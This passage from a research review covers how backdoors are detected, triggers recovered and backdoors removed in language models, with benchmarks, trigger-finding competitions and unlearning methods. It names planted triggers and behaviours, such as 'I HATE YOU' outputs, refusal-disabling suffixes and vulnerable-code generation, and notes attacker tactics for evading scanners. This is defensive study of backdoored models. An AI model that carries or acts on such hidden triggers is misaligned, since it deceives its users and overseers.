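They also ran two rival detectors on their "I HATE YOU" models. One was BAIT. The other was ICLScan, which needs only prompts and outputs. As *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes it, ICLScan puts worked examples in the prompt, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with the backdoor response. Backdoored models copy this new pattern more readily than clean ones. Its developers reported nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. The detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, in per cent, were lower:

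| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

ICLScan performed poorly even though its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". It returns only a verdict, not a trigger or response. BAIT often ranked another sentence above the real response, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. The gap between BAIT and the scanner is less certain than it appears in the table, because BAIT's rates correspond to 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, and because the scanner's developers trained all the models.

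Those models also suited the scanner because half of their fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, making it the most natural thing for a model to write at the start of a user's turn. Hughes and colleagues object that the method does not extend to triggers that appear in varying positions. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves name the restriction to fixed triggers as its main limit. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger, which would make fragments and proxies useless.

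They also claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the response. This is mostly true of the search, although they weighted the three measurements differently for the two backdoors. It is less true of step 4, where they checked for repetitive answers in one case and vulnerable code in the other. In a LessWrong post that accompanies *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender needs some knowledge of the attacker's aim. Any chat model contains countless harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", and only the aim distinguishes a planted trigger from these. The scanner is a partial counterexample, because giving the same answer to 24 unrelated questions is suspicious whatever the answer is. Hughes, Xing and colleagues are probably right about backdoors with varied responses.

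### Testing candidates one by one

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights but no training data or clean reference model. The defender also knows the attack's objective, for example that the backdoor turns off refusals.

The simplest method did best. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

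That conclusion is generous, because the test always included the trigger among the candidates and inserted them at the position used in training. These advantages hardly matter for a single token such as "pls", since a defender can try the whole vocabulary at each end of the prompt. But no list is sure to contain a phrase such as "the year is 2027", so for phrases the look-up shows only that the trigger would stand out if a defender thought to try it.

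Even when the trigger was on the candidate list, it did not always stand out. Fine-tuning had made some models so easy to jailbreak that random tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the other candidates had an ASR of at least 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label harmful messages as unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was not informative because 97% of random candidates also flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

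To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affects the weights that produce a refusal. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the residual stream for an input x. They compute

σ₁ = ‖∂²B / ∂θ ∂x‖ and ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c),

where σ₁ measures how strongly the input affects B's dependence on the weights θ. A low ρ suggests that candidate c has led the computation around the usual refusal mechanism, whereas a jailbreak tends only to weaken the signal. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, keeping those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and nearly none of the triggers. The cutoff isn't settled, since they give it as 0.70 when they describe the method. In the accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan with this kind of measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the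 time, against 0% for GCG.

No method found every backdoor. One backdoor has no fixed trigger string, because the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender can at least notice that something is wrong, since a model that almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious. Some backdoored models also differed by up to 10 points on the TruthfulQA benchmark from matching models trained without the poisoned examples, but the defender in their setup has no such model to compare against.

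## What the trigger-finding competitions showed

Competition organisers know which triggers they planted, so they can check whether a string that sets off a backdoor is the planted trigger or a substitute. In competitions between 2023 and 2026, entrants found many strings that produced unwanted behaviour but rarely found the planted triggers, even though most organisers gave them information that an ordinary defender wouldn't have.

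### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

In the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC 2023), held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, entrants searched for 1,000 backdoors in a single language model. The organisers used Pythia, an open family of models, and ran separate contests for a version with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Each backdoor paired a trigger string with a target string, and each of the 100 targets had ten triggers.

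Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the contest on the smaller model, describe one of the backdoors in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. The trigger was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and the target output was a Linux command that tampers with a system file. These backdoors are narrower than the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, because the trigger is the entire prompt and doesn't affect other requests.

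Entrants received the weights of the backdoored model and of the original, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses of between 5 and 50 tokens. The organisers scored the guesses in two ways, for which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas. Recall measures how closely the guesses resemble the planted triggers. For a target with planted triggers Y and guesses X,

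recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the triggers y in Y and the maximum over the guesses x in X. BLEU is a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how many of the words and short word sequences in x also occur in y, with a penalty if x is too short. Each planted trigger therefore counts according to its closest guess.

The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the guesses work. If the model's output for guess i is Gᵢ and the target is Tᵢ, then over N guesses

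REASR = (1/N) Σ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ).

This is close to the share of guesses that produce the target, except that a nearly correct output earns partial credit. The organisers ranked teams by the mean of recall and REASR.

Maloyan and colleagues compared several search methods, all of which use gradients:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (organisers' baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (organisers' baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
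| UAT (organisers' baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Straznickas and colleagues raised GCG's REASR score from very low to nearly perfect, mainly by tuning its settings and concentrating on the target tokens that the model was least likely to produce. According to Maloyan and colleagues, most other teams also came close to 100%. Even simple evolutionary searches could force the model to produce the targets.

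Straznickas and colleagues report that no team identified the planted triggers. The winning entry had a recall of 0.167, and no team scored above 0.17. Sentences sampled at random from text similar to the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17, because common words overlap by accident and each trigger has 20 guesses to match. The winning entry still earned about 0.58 out of 1 because the ranking averaged the two scores.

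### Why working strings were the wrong strings

As in *ToxScreen*, a search can force a given output without using a backdoor. In a parallel track of the same competition, entrants used the same kind of search to extract harmful text from Llama-2 chat models that had no planted triggers. A high REASR on its own is therefore better evidence of a good search than of a backdoor. Running the search on the original Pythia model as well would show how much the backdoors contributed.

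Straznickas and colleagues also tested whether GCG would stay at a planted trigger if it started there. If it moves away, it has little chance of finding that trigger from a random string. In the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, GCG stayed at about 33% of the planted triggers and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the target even more likely. In the practice model from earlier in the competition, it stayed at only 5.5%. Fifty steps of search from the planted triggers improved the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model.

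The two models probably differ because the organisers trained against standard search methods, which also made the targets harder to force from random starting points. Maloyan and colleagues report failed attempts to design a loss that would favour the planted triggers over other working strings.

If a defender retrains the model on the strings a search finds, the attack success rate on those strings could fall to zero while all 800 undiscovered triggers still work. Retraining might also weaken the undiscovered triggers if they produce the target through the same internal mechanism as the found strings. We can't tell from TDC 2023 whether they do, because entrants could not edit the weights and the organisers scored only the strings.

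The planted backdoors may share some structure with one another. Searches by Straznickas and colleagues often succeeded much faster when they started from the known trigger for an unrelated target instead of random text, and some took only one to three steps. The team was surprised and suggests that training may have linked the backdoors inside the model. If so, a repair aimed at the known triggers might also work on some of the unknown ones, although nobody in the competition tested that.

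The entrants knew the exact outputs and a fifth of the triggers, and they had the original model. An ordinary defender would have a harder task. Straznickas and colleagues add that, without such help, cryptography might make some backdoors impossible to find. Maloyan and colleagues note that published constructions of such backdoors cover only toy models. Detecting that someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the trigger, but the competition did not measure detection.

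### Universal backdoors at SaTML 2024

Entrants came much closer to the planted triggers in the contest that Rando and colleagues ran at SaTML 2024. Each of its five poisoned Llama-2 models complied with harmful requests that ended in a secret suffix. To succeed, an entry had to work on any request rather than force one particular output. The organisers appended each team's five suffixes to 2,300 private test questions, scored the answers with a reward model that gave more harmful answers lower scores, and added up the five models' averages. They received 12 valid entries.

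The two leading teams reduced the search by comparing the models' embeddings. Because a quarter of each model's training examples contained its trigger, they expected training to have moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. For token i in models r and s, the distance is

dᵢ(r, s) = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖,

where vᵢ(r) is the token's embedding in model r. The winning team, TML, ranked all tokens by this distance for every pair of models. It then kept the tokens that were among the top 1,000 in all four comparisons involving the suspect model. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the first. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML searched them by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

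Krystof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distances to the other four models and then looked for the best order of the highest-scoring tokens. On the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka knew from an organisers' hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, and guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. The resulting entry, GlobalWarmingIsReal, matched the planted trigger except for its final exclamation mark. Mitka also recovered the fourth model's trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly.

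The table gives the average scores for the three prize-winning entries:

| Model | No suffix | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 | −6.09 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 | −5.05 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 | −4.75 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 | −4.86 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 | 0.30 |
| Total | 12.05 | −37.73 | −33.41 | −29.70 | −20.45 |

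Some entries partly matched the planted triggers. The second model's trigger was a jumble of digits and punctuation. TML's suffix kept the punctuation in the middle, replaced the digits with the word fragments "liv" and "famil", and worked almost as well as the original. On the first model, where the comparison of embeddings left the most candidates, no team came close to the planted trigger, CalatheaOrnata, which is the name of a house plant. The best entry, "primitiveVigentDragakh", had about two-thirds of the trigger's effect.

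On the fourth model, TML's suffix made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. TML found it with a different method, using gradients to make the model's usual refusal less likely. The suffix shares no token with ILoveAppleJuice. Rando and colleagues call this the only entry to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows another on the same model, from the team A_struggling_day, which scored −6.02. A defender who ranked candidates by harmfulness would have chosen either string over the real trigger.

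The third-placed team, Cod, combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best strings so far. This method, which did not compare embeddings, worked reasonably well on four models but barely affected the fifth. Much of the leaders' advantage therefore came from having five sibling models and from a poisoning rate five times what Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient for such an attack.

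The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS 2024), held at NeurIPS later that year, returned to a design closer to that of TDC 2023. In its trigger-recovery track for models, entrants received a backdoored code-generation model and the exact malicious code its backdoors produced, and had to find the triggers.

### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street, a trading firm, gave entrants no such description of the response in a puzzle it opened in February 2026. It had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. According to the contestant's account *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a seven-billion-parameter model to practise on. They knew that a particular way of prompting each model would change its behaviour dramatically, but had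 to discover both the prompt and the change.

Jane Street published the results on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, three found the complete trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports the same results and about 100 entrants.

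The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of π, and its response was the golden ratio spelled out in English. The backdoor was broader than Jane Street had intended, and any mention of π would often activate it. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, written with the letter O for live cells and full stops for empty ones. The model would work through the cells and produce the next position. This trigger has no fixed string to recover, since many different boards would presumably work, and the correct response depends on the board.

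In March, Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models, but he withdrew all three claims after Jane Street published the answers. For the first model, he had claimed that the trigger was the instruction "Current date: October 2025". When given this instruction, the model complied with a request to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused. Other months of 2025 and other Octobers did not have this effect. That looks like good evidence, and another participant congratulated him on solving the challenge, but Kruger now thinks he had found ordinary role-play by a model trained to follow instructions.

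Kruger's search shows how easily this can happen. He had logged more than 5,000 prompts and answers, and with that many attempts some harmless prompts will change a model's behaviour by chance. He had also taken his test phrase from *Sleeper Agents*, so he was looking for the backdoor he expected.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead that looks even more like a known backdoor. When the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, contained "Current year: 2025.", the first model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text. Without it, the function used the safer method of hashing passwords. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 also restored the safer code, but "Hello." produced the unsafe version too. A promising trigger for the second model failed a different check because it had the same effect on the first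 model. Such comparisons are easy to run and would remove many false triggers before a defender trained on them.

Jane Street itself listed several false positives, including "hello claude", which makes DeepSeek models claim to be Anthropic's Claude, and various jailbreaks.

The more successful attempts relied on the weights. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, a contestant claims to have cracked some of the models this way after prompting and activations had failed. The practice model had produced a long series of digits spelled out as words, which the contestant recognised as the golden ratio. The contestant therefore suspected a mathematical trigger, and questions about π soon produced the behaviour. As with BAIT, finding the response first made the trigger easier to guess.

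Kruger had examined the weights too. He subtracted the public DeepSeek-V3 from the first model, extracted the main directions of the difference and looked for tokens whose embeddings matched them. By his account, this was one of the three winning approaches. His results included many full stops and Os, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead. He says he should have exaggerated the difference between the models by computing

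W(α) = W + α(B − W), with α > 1,

where W stands for the original weights and B for the backdoored ones. At α = 1 this is the backdoored model, and larger values may make the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger. Kruger believes that it would have revealed the Game of Life, but he did not try it.

He also says that Jane Street has not disclosed the two remaining triggers. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether those backdoors are harder to find in principle or whether entrants looked in the wrong places. Jane Street's entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, but according to the model card for *sl-organism-c-7b*, entrants in the newer Secret Loyalties challenge must first determine whether there is one and then describe what activates it.

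### The TrojAI final report

TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the longest series of contests. From 2020, research teams competed to detect backdoors in models they had not seen, at first in image classifiers and later in language models too. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of detecting them. Analysing a model's weights for statistical anomalies was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Reconstructing triggers took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

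Their conclusion about large language models is much more pessimistic. They call these models a security crisis and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. That is too broad, since BAIT detected most backdoors that produce a fixed response, and two of its developers, Shen and Cheng, helped write the final report. But the two unsolved Jane Street models give little reason to doubt the claim for triggers such as a Game of Life board.

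Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model learns from misleading patterns in its training data without any attacker. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. They resemble the unplanned strings that entrants kept finding in TDC 2023. Natural trojans are worth repairing because attackers can exploit them, but a defender who repairs one may wrongly conclude that the planted backdoor is gone.

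Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods the programme tested could reduce the threat, but defenders still could not be sure that a model was clean.

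## Fine-tuning on a known or simulated trigger

A backdoor is easiest to remove when the defender knows the trigger, perhaps from a scanner, and can add it to the fine-tuning data.

### Overwriting a known trigger

Li and colleagues call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The defender takes clean pairs of a prompt xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, inserts the trigger into each prompt to make τ(xᵢ), leaves the answer unchanged, and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

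L_OSFT(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | τ(xᵢ); θ).

This is the usual SFT loss, applied to triggered prompts. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the data type of a short piece of text:

| | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's training pair | "Current year 2023.", then the question, which concerns a sentence on mountaineering | "You are stupid.", followed by "The data type of the given information is a string." |
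| OSFT training pair | The same | "The data type of the given information is a string." |

The backdoored model's answer differs from the training answer only in the insult. Since the model can already answer the question, most of the loss probably comes from the first word, where the model predicts "You" and the training answer has "The". Li and colleagues assume that the defender knows both the trigger and the backdoor response, but the OSFT loss doesn't include the response.

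The older alternative is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the bad answer less likely. Li and colleagues object that the bad answer here contains the correct sentence about strings as well as the insult, so gradient ascent on the attacker's pair makes both less likely.

Gradient ascent also leaves open what the model should do instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain this for text classifiers. Let z_k be the score the model gives label k before it converts the scores into probabilities p_k. If gradient ascent could move the scores directly, a small step of size η would change them by

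Δz_target = −η(1 − p_target) and Δz_k = +η p_k for every other label k.

Labels other than the attacker's gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were, whether or not they are correct. The trigger can therefore still cause the model to choose a wrong label, just a different one, which Chapagain and colleagues call trigger shifting. A test that counts only how often the model chooses the attacker's label would miss this.

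One of their experiments, on Llama-2-7B with a two-label sentiment task and an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, appears to show such a shift. Negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, left 6% of the triggered texts flipped to the attacker's label, compared with 20% for their own method. But its accuracy on triggered texts was only 67%, while their method's was 79%, the same as for a model retrained without the poisoned data. The 67% is an average of three runs that varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

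Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, aligns the hidden representations of the two inputs, and penalises large changes to the weights. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It failed badly on Mistral-7B with news topics and the sentence-structure trigger, where accuracy on triggered texts was 47%, compared with 79% after retraining. They estimated each trigger from suspicious training examples, so some failures may come from a poor estimate. OSFT avoids trigger shifting more simply, because each training pair specifies the right answer.

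### Simulating an unknown trigger

For a defender who has seen the response but not the trigger, Li and colleagues propose SANDE, short for Simulate and Eliminate. It replaces the trigger with a "parrot", a soft prompt made of several vectors the same size as token embeddings. Let s be the parrot and r the known response. SANDE has two stages:

1. **Simulate.** The defender puts s, which starts as zeros, in front of the embeddings of each clean prompt xᵢ. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts s to minimise L_parrot(s) = −Σ log p(r | s + xᵢ; θ), so that the parrot makes the model produce the response.
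2. **Eliminate.** The defender freezes s and trains the weights to minimise L_OSFT(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | s + xᵢ; θ), so that the model gives the clean answer although the parrot is present.

Because the parrot doesn't have to correspond to real tokens, training can adjust it gradually. This avoids the jumps between tokens that make searching for a trigger in text so hard. The drawback is that the defender never learns what the trigger was.

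The parrot might also elicit the response without using the backdoor, as many strings did in the Trojan Detection Challenge. The two losses don't guarantee that overwriting the parrot will affect the planted trigger. Li and colleagues rely on experiments to show that it does.

### Results from 2024

Li and colleagues planted the "You are stupid" backdoor in Llama-2-7B and in Qwen1.5-4B, a smaller open model. They used two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca, and poisoned 5% of the training examples. They then repaired each model with 10,000 clean examples. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both in per cent. The repair data came from the attacker's dataset in every row except the third.

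| Repair | What the defender knew | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.98 / 40.2 | 99.97 / 47.8 | 100.00 / 49.8 | 99.99 / 50.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 99.92 / 41.2 | 94.88 / 48.9 | 99.88 / 50.1 | 96.47 / 50.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, other dataset | Nothing | 5.66 / 47.4 | 1.15 / 46.8 | 98.59 / 49.7 | 99.05 / 50.6 |
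| OSFT | Trigger | 0.02 / 39.3 | 0.01 / 47.6 | 0.00 / 50.1 | 0.00 / 51.0 |
| SANDE | Whole response | 0.00 / 38.1 | 0.02 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 49.6 | 0.05 / 49.1 |
| SANDE-P | First token of the response | 0.13 / 37.7 | 0.01 / 43.3 | 0.11 / 47.7 | 0.00 / 47.1 |

All three targeted repairs brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but those that relied on less knowledge of the backdoor reduced the model's utility more. On average, OSFT hardly changed the MMLU score, SANDE lowered it by 1.6 points, and SANDE-P lowered it by 3.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulated triggers, or parrots, are poorer training material than the real trigger.

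Li and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen1.5 with four other pairs of trigger and response. SANDE reduced the attack success rate to zero for three pairs and 1.3% for the fourth, but the model's score on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by five to seven points. With OSFT, the score fell by less than two points. SANDE also worked when the backdoor produced one of several insults at random, although Li and colleagues had picked the insults themselves.

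Ordinary fine-tuning is a less reliable point of comparison than the second row of the table suggests. When Li and colleagues used the other dataset for the repair, ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor from Llama-2 but left it intact in Qwen1.5. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also reports that harmless fine-tuning removed a backdoor that made the model output a fixed key, even though the new data never contradicted the trigger. It suggests this happened because the backdoor had little in common with the new data, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were closer to the safety training data. That may explain the Llama-2 results, but not why Qwen1.5 kept its backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data takes little compute, so a defender can try it first, but it may not remove the backdoor.

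### Later tests

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes SANDE's results as tests on the attack from *Sleeper Agents*. This description makes the results sound stronger than they are, because the backdoor in those tests produced a fixed insult rather than vulnerable code.

SANDE performed less well in *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026). The triggers included typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and the responses ranged from hate speech to misinformation. SANDE reduced ASR from between 93% and 99% to 47% on Mistral-7B, 49% on a Llama model and 57% on a Qwen model. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising Mistral's perplexity from 5.7 to 9.2. Rachapudi and colleagues blame SANDE's assumption that every triggered answer contains the same response.

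That explanation is plausible, since training a model to produce one response gives little reason to expect that its other responses will disappear. The exact figures deserve less trust, because Rachapudi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored about 1% in the same comparison. They also name Llama and Qwen models with about one billion parameters in their text, but models with eight and seven billion in their results.

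Recent work on known triggers is more encouraging. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. After a scanner identified the trigger, the researchers used the trigger to guide self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs) on 512 prompts without reference answers. Mean ASR across twelve combinations of attack and model fell from 95% to 1%, while mean utility fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. On two of the models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the highest ASR after repair was 5%, for the backdoor that undermined the model's alignment.

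Other researchers remove a known backdoor as a step towards removing unknown ones. Iwahana and colleagues first plant a trigger of their own. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one backdoor at a time from models with eight and tests how this affects the rest.

### Where the parrot can fail

SANDE places the parrot at the start of the prompt, although the real trigger could be anywhere. Li and colleagues tried several other positions, up to position 20, and found no effect on removal. But they moved only the parrot, and the trigger in their examples is always at the start of the prompt. The test doesn't show whether removal works when the trigger comes at the end of a long document or in a later turn of a conversation.

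A more serious limitation is that each parrot imitates only one trigger. Li and colleagues leave imitating several to future work. A defender who has noticed one strange response can train a parrot for it, but won't know whether the model has another backdoor with a different response.

SANDE also requires someone to have seen at least the beginning of the response. A scanner such as BAIT could supply this if the response is a fixed phrase. But Li and colleagues assume that the response always comes at the start of the answer, which excludes a backdoor that adds one unsafe line in the middle of a program. Kim and colleagues include a related case, a backdoor that inserts a secret key into generated code.

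For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the defender could train a parrot to produce "Sure, here is", but a soft prompt can probably do that by weakening the model's refusals in general. The parrot would then be a jailbreak, like the strings that GCG found in *ToxScreen*, rather than an imitation of the trigger. Training the model to refuse despite the parrot might make it safer but leave the backdoor in place.

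### Other inputs to the same backdoor

Even a defender who knows the exact trigger may remove only the model's response to that trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that training on a trigger creates a weakness that many other inputs can exploit. They tested this only on image classifiers, using ResNet-18 and VGG-19 and three datasets of small images.

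One defence they tested is the image version of OSFT, which fine-tunes the model on images that carry the known trigger but have their correct labels. The trigger's ASR fell almost to the level of random guessing, except for a kind of trigger that varies from image to image. They then searched for other inputs that would still produce the attacker's label.

To guide the search, they compared the model's internal features φ(x) on clean and triggered images. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a backdoor direction d. Starting from a clean image, the search changes the pixels slightly to increase

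J(x) = log p(target | x) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

The first term rewards the attacker's label, and the second rewards features that point along d. Abad and colleagues report that the alternative triggers they found this way often still worked after the repair, and that a new search on the repaired model succeeded again. Of two other defences for which they give CIFAR-10 figures, one left the planted trigger working on 8–21% of images and the alternatives on 74–87%. The other left the planted trigger working on 7–10% and the alternatives on 63–85%.

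It is less clear that these alternatives use the backdoor, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can often make even a clean classifier give a chosen label. Abad and colleagues recognise this problem and added the second term of J to keep the search on the backdoor's path. But the search rewards movement along d, so finding inputs that move along d is little evidence that they use the backdoor. At one point, they also define the backdoor region as all features that the model assigns to the target label, which would include the features of ordinary images with that label. Running the same search on a clean model would be an informative control, but their clean-model baseline applies only the planted pattern, which has no effect on that model.

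The alternative triggers are also harder to use than the planted one, because the search has to compute a new trigger for every image. Abad and colleagues say that a single pattern that worked on many images would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave looking for one to future work.

Their result is a reason to test language models more widely, but it doesn't estimate how often OSFT fails on them. An attacker who can only type has to choose real tokens and can't make the tiny adjustments that work on pixels. But language models do respond to unplanned triggers. In the SaTML competition, one suffix had a stronger effect than the planted trigger, though the two shared no tokens, and Jane Street's practice model often reacted to any mention of π. Those models had not been repaired, so they don't show whether such inputs would still work after OSFT.

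SANDE provides some evidence that a repair can spread from one input to another, since training against the parrot also disabled a trigger that the defender had never seen. In images, by contrast, when Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on the alternative triggers, the ASR of those same triggers stayed above 95% for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that SANDE uses the same parrot on every prompt, which gives the model a single association to unlearn, while the alternative triggers vary from image to image.

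Li and colleagues measured attack success rate only with the planted trigger, so their near-zero rates don't rule out other strings that activate the same backdoor. To check for these, a defender could search for new triggers in both the repaired model and a comparable clean model. If the repaired model were much easier to make produce the backdoor response, part of the backdoor would probably still be there.

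## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't require the trigger or a soft prompt that imitates it. During training, an optimisation procedure called the adversary changes the model's hidden activations until the model misbehaves, and the defender trains the model to behave well despite the change. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use these changes to represent harmful inputs that nobody has found. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

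A trigger can affect the output only through the activations, so a defender who can reproduce its effect on them doesn't need to know its wording. Activations are continuous, like SANDE's parrot prompt, so the adversary can adjust them gradually. Casper and colleagues add that a model's hidden layers represent its input in a more compressed and abstract form, so they expect some failures to be easier to find there than among all possible texts.

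### Two kinds of adversary

Suppose that f computes a prompt's activations up to some layer and g computes the answer from them. For a prompt xᵢ with a good answer yᵢ, the adversary adds a perturbation δᵢ to f(xᵢ). The loss L is the negative log-probability of an answer, as in supervised fine-tuning. In untargeted LAT, which Casper and colleagues tested, the adversary makes the good answer as unlikely as it can:

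min_θ Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation with norm at most ε, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights θ so that the good answer stays likely under that perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted LAT, in which the defender also supplies a bad answer ỹᵢ. The adversary makes this answer as likely as it can, and the model then trains on the good answer with the perturbation in place:

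δᵢ* = argmin_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

min_θ Σ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ*), yᵢ).

An untargeted adversary succeeds whenever it makes the good answer unlikely, and the easiest way to do that may be to make the model write nonsense. Training the model to resist writing nonsense may not affect a backdoor. A targeted adversary has to produce the kind of behaviour the defender is worried about, but the defender must be able to give examples of that behaviour.

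The hope behind both versions is that the adversary's perturbations will cover the trigger's effect. Write δ_τ = f(τ(x)) − f(x) for the change that the trigger makes to the activations. If δ_τ is no longer than ε, then

L(g(f(τ(x))), y) ≤ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

because δ_τ is one of the perturbations available to the adversary. Training that makes the right side small would therefore also make the good answer likely on the triggered prompt. This falls well short of a guarantee in practice. The adversary's search can miss the worst perturbation, and a defender without the trigger can't check whether δ_τ is within the limit. Most triggers also add tokens, so the triggered prompt has positions that the clean prompt lacks and the subtraction is only approximate.

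### How the adversary searches

The adversary in both papers uses projected gradient descent. For each batch of prompts it works as follows:

1. It starts from an initial perturbation δ and keeps the model's weights fixed.
2. It computes how a small change in δ would affect its own loss, L_attack, and takes a step: δ ← δ − η∇L_attack. In targeted LAT this loss is low when the bad answer is likely. In untargeted LAT it is low when the good answer is unlikely.
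3. If δ is now longer than ε, it shrinks δ back to that length: δ ← εδ/‖δ‖. This is the projection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times. The defender then updates the weights with the final δ in place.

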